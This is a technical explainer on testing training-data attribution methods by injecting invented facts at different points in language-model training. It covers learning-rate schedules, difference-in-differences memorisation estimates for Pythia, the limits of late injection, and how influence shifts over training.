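Under a decaying schedule, facts injected early and late in training differ in the learning rate at injection, the amount of training that follows, and how much the model has already learned. A crossed design separates these factors by injecting facts at the same points in two runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a decaying rate.

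*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* tested combinations of timing and learning-rate schedule for whole blocks of data. A 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. The best timing for the mathematics reversed when the schedule changed, whether mathematics made up 10%, 25% or 48% of the added tokens.

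The one-direction model suggests how large the difference could be for single facts. The table gives the real effects for $a=4$, with the same peak rate in both runs.

| Injection point | Constant rate | Linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.82 | 0.05 |

At a constant learning rate, the fact injected at 95% of training has about 20 times the effect of the one injected at 20%, while under linear decay the early fact has about 4.5 times the effect of the late one. A method that produces the same profile of scores under both schedules must therefore be wrong under at least one of them. Since each run can hold facts at every injection point, the design needs only four runs, one with and one without the injected documents under each schedule.

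Three comparisons then help to separate the causes:

- **Constant rate, effect at the end of the run.** All facts have the same learning rate, so differences come from the amount of later training and from what the model knew at the time.
- **Constant rate, effect 5,000 steps after each injection.** The amount of later training is now equal too, which leaves only the state of the model.
- **Decaying rate, effect 5,000 steps after each injection.** Any difference that was absent from the previous comparison is probably due to the learning rate.

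The second and third comparisons need checkpoints from both the injected and the clean run, and attribution scores for the model at those checkpoints.

Comparing the same injection point across the two schedules also keeps the number of remaining steps equal, but it mixes two effects of the learning rate. In the table, a fact injected 80% of the way through the run has 41% as much effect under decay as at a constant rate, because its initial step is a fifth as large but about twice as much of it survives. Measuring the effect soon after injection, as well as at the end, separates the two.

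*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* also tried starting the learning-rate decay when the mathematics data was introduced, so that the learning rate at that point was the same however early or late it came. Compared with a constant rate, this lowered the final loss on mathematics in the ordinary models but raised it in the main experiments with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. A timing profile may therefore not transfer between architectures, even with the same schedule.

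### When the run cannot be repeated

A clean run is too expensive for many models. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses the checkpoints of a single run to estimate the average effect of training on a group of documents. Its method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics and compares the model's improvement on documents it trained on with its improvement over the same period on documents it never trained on.

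Write $\bar Y_c(g)$ for the average log probability, at checkpoint $c$, of documents the model saw at step $g$, and $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ for the average over unseen documents. The estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \left[\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\right]-\left[\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\right]$$

Here $g-1$ is the last checkpoint before the model saw the documents. In a made-up example, the averages per token are:

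| | Before exposure | Final model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents seen at step $g$ | −2.90 | −2.60 | +0.30 |
| Documents never seen | −2.80 | −2.55 | +0.25 |

The estimated effect is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, which makes each token about 5% more probable. Comparing only the final values would give −0.05 and wrongly suggest that training on the documents did harm, because the seen documents were harder to predict from the start. The estimator removes that initial difference.

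It relies on two assumptions. The first, *parallel trends*, is that the model would have improved as much on the seen documents as on the unseen ones if it had not trained on them. This is weaker than assuming that the two groups are equally difficult, but it can still fail. If the training data shifts towards mathematics late in the run, the model will improve faster on mathematical documents whether or not it has seen them, so both groups need the same mix of subjects.

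The other assumption is *no anticipation*, which means training on a document has no effect before it happens. A near-copy earlier in the data would undermine this, because the model would have learned part of the content before the recorded date. Lesci and colleagues therefore used models trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates.

The estimator is also less noisy than a comparison of final values if the correlation $\rho$ between documents' log probabilities before and after exposure is above 0.5. Its variance is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the comparison. At $\rho = 0.95$, the variance is a tenth as large, the same reduction as from measuring ten times as many documents.

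When difference-in-differences is applied to an injection test, the outcome can be the log probability of the answer to a query, and the facts kept out of training are the natural comparison group. Its estimate can differ from that of a paired run, which compares the model with a clean run. Training on hundreds of invented passages may improve a model's predictions of answers in that style, even for facts kept out of training. Difference-in-differences subtracts this shared improvement, while a paired run includes it. Both methods give only averages for groups of facts.

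### What the Pythia models had retained

Lesci and colleagues applied the estimator to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They sampled 100 text sequences from every 1,000 steps of training, plus 2,000 from a validation set, and measured each sequence's log probability at every thousandth step. Their main analysis stops at step 95,000 of 143,000, where the models finish their first pass through the data.

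The effect at the first checkpoint after exposure was larger early in training and fell as the learning rate fell. By step 95,000 the order had reversed, and the most recent sequences had the largest remaining effect. For many earlier sequences, the estimate was no longer statistically significant. On average, the effect stopped shrinking after about 25,000 further steps.

Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. The smallest showed no detectable effect beyond the first checkpoint. The pattern over time was similar across sizes. The profile of the 410-million-parameter model predicted that of the 12-billion-parameter model well, but the profiles of the two smallest models predicted it less well. Someone planning a large injection test could therefore use a model of a few hundred million parameters to choose the windows, but probably not a much smaller one.

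The original *Pythia* study found that a text's position did not affect whether the model memorised it. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the different measures explain the disagreement. When they used the share of correctly predicted tokens instead of log probability, most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared.

These profiles describe models at step 95,000, with a third of the training run left. The cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate only to about a third of its peak, and the effects of the most recent sequences had had little time to fade. The results are a good reason to expect the true profile at that checkpoint to rise towards the end, but they don't establish its shape for the final model. Non-significant estimates based on 100 sequences also don't rule out small, lasting effects.

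Lesci and colleagues suggest that high learning rates overwrite earlier information and that lower rates later in the run protect it. That fits Pagliardini and colleagues' results, but all the Pythia models have learning-rate schedules with the same shape, so their profiles can't separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of the number of remaining steps.

### Symptoms of a failed test

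Some unexpected results come from the attribution method and others from the way the researchers set up the test.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of late facts score low, and the final model answers no better than the clean one | The model never learned the facts, perhaps because the learning rate was close to zero | Inject earlier; don't count the low scores as misses |
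| AUC is high against all documents but about 0.5 within the window | The score depends on date | Report the window-matched result |
| Injected documents score highly for queries about other injected facts | The score responds to style | Use other injected documents for comparison |
| A tilt towards late facts disappears when gradients are normalised | Gradient lengths differ, for example because gradients shrink after exposure | Compare both versions with the true profile, because the tilt may match the real effects |
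| The scored profile is the same under both schedules | The method ignores timing and learning rate | Use a method that follows the training run |
| The clean model already answers correctly | The facts are guessable, or the ordinary data contains them | Replace the facts |
| The true profile changes with the number of injected facts | The facts interfere with one another | Inject fewer facts, or make them less alike |
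| Average scores match the real effects, but few early sources reach the top ten | Early scores are noisier | Report averages and rankings separately |

Facts that the model never learned can subtly distort the comparison. If researchers drop all of them, only the facts that were easiest to learn may remain in the late windows, and the groups no longer match. It is safer to compute both profiles with all the facts, then repeat with only the learned ones and report any difference.

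## Judging whether late-injected facts can stand for knowledge learned early

Measuring a true timing profile can take a second full training run, so researchers often inject facts at the end of training or after it. An attribution method that finds the documents behind these facts may still fail to find those behind facts the model learned early.

Yu and colleagues openly substitute late-injected facts for knowledge learned early. They fine-tune a finished model, Qwen3.5-4B, on fictitious facts to imitate pretraining data, in which many documents state the same fact. They use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The new facts are therefore stored in parameters that were not trained during pretraining. The *DataDignity* benchmark also starts from finished models, already tuned to follow instructions.

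*DATE-LM* (2025), another benchmark, fine-tunes models on a mix of true and false statements. Llama 3.1 8B got no better at giving the true answers, probably because it already knew them from pretraining, but it gave the false ones far more often. Tracing a false answer back to the fine-tuning data tests whether a method can explain a recent change, not whether it could find the pretraining documents behind the true answers.

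Facts learned early in pretraining and facts injected late differ in the model's state at exposure, the learning rate and the amount of training that follows. An early fact also probably appeared again later in training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo recalled frequent facts more reliably than rare ones, even at early checkpoints. The facts a model can recall early are therefore mostly common ones, which keep recurring in the data.

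### The case for late injection

Injecting a fact late in training takes less compute. In a run of 100,000 steps, a fact injected at step 95,000 needs only 5,000 steps of training from a saved checkpoint, compared with 80,000 for a fact injected at step 20,000. The model is also more likely to retain the late fact when queried, unless the learning rate is already close to zero at injection. Timing may make little difference to immediate learning, since Chang and colleagues found that OLMo learned new passages about as well at a late checkpoint as at an early one.

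Many failures of attribution methods also have nothing to do with timing, and late injection can expose them. Yu and colleagues found one in the loss function. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the usual loss is $-\ln p$. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, when computing gradients for attribution. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

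$$\nabla(-\ln p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

For a token that the model predicts with 99% probability, the usual gradient is one hundredth as long as the other gradient. The tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore add almost nothing to a document's score, while the rest of the text adds noise.

In one test, each of 50 facts was taught by 50 documents, and an equal number of irrelevant documents imitated the wording of the queries. A plain product of gradients found 1% of the sources. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, and changing the loss alone raised it to 35%. With both changes, the method found every source. The researchers could discover how much these changes helped without testing facts learned early in training.

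The factor $1-p$ also makes gradients shrink after exposure, so the new loss might reduce the bias towards late facts in checkpoint sums. A benchmark that contains only recent facts can't show whether it does.

Failure on late facts is often more informative than success. If a method that follows the training run can't trace facts that have a clear effect and were injected only a few thousand steps before the end, it will probably do worse on early facts, because its errors grow with the number of remaining steps. Step-by-step TracIn is an exception because it gives late facts low scores under a decaying schedule, so it could miss them and still rank early sources highly.

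### What a late test leaves out

To trace an early fact, a method has to estimate how much of the original change survived tens of thousands of updates. A late fact hardly tests this estimate. Suppose a method's estimate of the surviving share is off by 2% for every 1,000 steps. The table shows its estimates for the two facts in the example run.

| Error per 1,000 steps | Estimated ÷ real effect, step 95,000 | Estimated ÷ real effect, step 20,000 |
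|---|---|---|
| 2% too high | 1.10 | 4.9 |
| 2% too low | 0.90 | 0.20 |

With either error, the method looks accurate to within about 10% in a late test. Over the whole run, however, the first error makes the method overrate the early fact 4.4-fold relative to the late one, and the second produces a 4.6-fold recency bias.

Real errors won't compound this evenly, but measured accuracy can still depend heavily on the stage of training. The checkpoint approximation of Nishida and colleagues was nearly exact for late data but much less accurate near the start, so testing it only on late data would have overstated its accuracy for early data.

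Testing with late-injected facts gives a different advantage to methods that use only the final checkpoint, because a late passage's gradient may be nearly the same at that checkpoint as it was when the model trained on the passage. For an early fact, most of the model's development happens between exposure and the final checkpoint.

Researchers who can only inject facts late can make them more like facts learned early by continuing to train the model. They can measure the facts' real effects and attribution scores 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps after the injection, using a copy of the model that never saw the facts for comparison. If the scores become less accurate with more training, researchers shouldn't extend the late result to early facts. If the scores stay accurate, the inference is safer, although this test doesn't cover a model that saw the facts when it knew very little.

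### How influence changes as a model develops

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the influence of one example on another depends on the model's stage of development. To measure this influence, they sample many slightly altered copies of a checkpoint and record each copy's loss on both examples. If the two losses rise and fall together (a positive covariance), giving more weight to one example should lower the loss on the other.

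Their prediction comes from singular learning theory, which describes training as a series of transitions between competing solutions. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the probability has moved to a new solution, and write $d_i$ and $d_j$ for the differences in average loss on the two examples between the new solution and the old one. The covariance is then

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \text{average covariance within each solution} + \pi(1-\pi)\,d_i\,d_j$$

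The second term is largest halfway through the transition, when $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25. If the covariance within each solution is 0.1 and the new solution lowers both losses by 1, the total rises to 0.35 at the midpoint and then returns to 0.1. If the new solution lowers one loss by 1 and raises the other by 1, the total falls to −0.15 at the midpoint, so an example that used to help now does harm. The sign can also change permanently if the covariance within the new solution differs from that within the old one.

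Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learned the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. The dog example helped the network with the sparrow while it was learning what animals have in common, but hurt once it had to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern.

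They also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing it around pass 3,000 did the most harm to the network's learning of the cat, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier.

This is good evidence that an example's immediate influence depends on timing. The result isn't a true timing profile, because the researchers measured the loss during the 100 passes rather than at the end of training. The network can fit all eight objects, so later training would probably remove most of the difference.

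Researchers studying Pythia 14M grouped tokens by their role in the text. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets improved the model's predictions of closing brackets, and vice versa, but the effect soon reversed. Induction patterns, which are sequences a model can predict because they appeared earlier in the same text, began to influence one another more strongly around step 128, and this influence peaked at about step 30,000.

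A separate experiment, which changed the training itself, found that the same data could help or hinder learning depending on when it was given extra weight. In a model with 3 million parameters, the researchers gave induction patterns four times their usual weight for 500 steps at a time. Doing this in the first 1,500 steps delayed the induction ability or prevented it from developing properly. Doing this after step 4,000 sped up its development, and the components responsible formed as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 in the ordinary run.

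None of these experiments tested facts. A passage that states an invented fact will probably always help with a question about that fact. The influence of related passages seems more likely to change sign. For instance, a document about a different Martian government might first teach the model what kind of answer to give and later make it confuse the two leaders.

A score from one checkpoint describes the relationship between two texts at that stage. For the dog and the sparrow, a late checkpoint would show only harm, although the dog had helped earlier. Adding up scores from several checkpoints gives a total of zero for an example that scores +3 early and −3 late. Lee and colleagues accept that such a total may be right as a summary of the whole run, but it hides the example's role at each stage. For an injection test, zero is the correct score only if the example has no effect on the final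 model.

### When models learn and lose natural facts

Late injection would be a more realistic test if models learned most of their facts late in pretraining. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *LMEnt*. They trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia. They also labelled the people, places and other entities in the text, including indirect mentions such as "the team", so they can look up the training steps at which a question's subject and answer appeared together.

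In one study, researchers tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. For the facts that appeared in each interval, they counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The model kept learning some facts while forgetting others, and the share of facts learned was highest in the last 20,000 steps. The timing varied by type of fact, with the most learning between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for questions about countries and between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for questions about religion.

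Frequency alone didn't determine whether the model learned or forgot a fact either. Over the whole period, the model learned 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

Gottesman and colleagues report that the interval with the most learning had the lowest learning rate. That fits a model trained for one pass, which takes about 109,000 steps. However, their appendix labels the matching plot of net gains as coming from the six-pass model. In that run, step 100,000 is about 15% of the way through, when the learning rate on a cosine schedule would still be close to its peak. Until someone confirms which model the result describes, it is weak evidence about learning at low rates.

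*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* concludes that OLMo acquires much of its factual knowledge early. This finding and the one from *LMEnt* may describe the same amount of training, even though they appear to disagree. At about 4.2 million tokens per step, OLMo has trained on roughly 21 billion tokens by step 5,000, about as many as the longest *LMEnt* run contains in total.

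Natural facts also differ from injected ones in how documents express them. Among the more frequent facts in *LMEnt*, those the model answered correctly had a higher share of documents that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. Injected passages usually name both, so the model may learn them more easily than natural facts that appear equally often. The *LMEnt* finding is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing for a causal effect by replacing indirect mentions with names.

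### The first correct answer and the largest contribution

If a model first answers a question correctly late in training, the documents it saw late may not have contributed most, because the probabilities behind an answer change gradually even though the answer is only ever right or wrong. In a hypothetical example, three documents state the same fact. The margin is the log probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. It starts at −2.1, and the model answers correctly once the margin is above zero.

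| Document seen at | Immediate gain | Margin just afterwards | Gain left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the run | 1.5 | −0.60 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.0 | −0.15 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.5 | +0.10 | 0.45 |

The final margin is +0.05. The model first answers correctly after the third document, but the first document contributes twice as much to that margin as the third. If the effects add up, removing any one of the three would make the final answer wrong. A test that only checks whether the answer changes would therefore treat them as equally important.

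This could explain part of the late learning in *LMEnt*. Earlier documents may have brought many answers close to the threshold, so that a small further change was enough to cross it. A falling learning rate could produce that change even if the documents in that interval contributed nothing, because it averages out noise in the parameters.

A model can also answer correctly before it has learned the fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that models learn from related facts and make educated guesses, so it measures recall against the number of times the fact has appeared in training, rather than recording when the model first answers correctly.

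Gottesman and colleagues compared six checkpoints of a model, taken 100,000 steps apart, and found that its answers about some facts switched between right and wrong. The first correct answer about such a fact may reflect learning that the model later lost. To find what contributed most, researchers need to remove documents and measure the change in the final log probability.

### What each choice of injection time can support

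Many developers follow pretraining with mid-training, a further stage on selected data, and then fine-tuning. After these stages, a fact injected at the end of pretraining is no longer recent, and its score may have changed. When Nishida and colleagues measured progress towards the model at step 140,000 instead of the final one at step 143,000, the rankings of examples barely changed (correlation 0.997), but using much earlier checkpoints as the endpoint gave markedly different rankings. A ranking computed for the pretrained model may therefore not hold after another long stage of training.

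Comparing accuracy before and after such a stage can miss changes to individual facts. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) separates questions that change from wrong to right from those that change from right to wrong. If 12% of answers become right and 9% become wrong, accuracy rises by only 3 percentage points, although 21% of the answers have changed.

A wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't prove the fact is gone, either. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model new facts in twenty successive rounds. When the model could no longer answer questions about a fact, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. It still answered 77% of questions about a fresh fact supplied in the prompt, so it had not lost the general ability to use facts. Later facts may have blocked access to earlier ones without erasing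 them. Researchers should therefore check the log probability of the original answer before deciding that a document no longer has any effect.

Matlin and colleagues describe what evidence each kind of attribution claim needs and what that evidence leaves unproven. The table does something similar for injection tests.

| Injection | What a good result can support | What it leaves open | If mid-training or fine-tuning follows |
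|---|---|---|---|
| Different facts, all late | The method can find the sources of recently learned facts | Whether it can trace effects through long later training | The facts are no longer recent, so measure effects and scores again on the new final model |
| Different facts, all early | The method can find sources whose effects survived most of training | Whether it gives late documents too much credit | Effects may fade further or become harder to detect from answers, so put a clean model through the same stages |
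| Different facts across the whole run | The scores follow the real effects under this schedule | Whether this holds for other schedules, or for facts that recur | Inject some facts in the later stages too, or limit the claim to pretraining |
| Copies of the same fact across the whole run | The method can find the sources of a fact that recurs | Which copy contributed most, unless researchers also remove copies separately | Later data may repeat or contradict the fact, so count those documents as possible influences |
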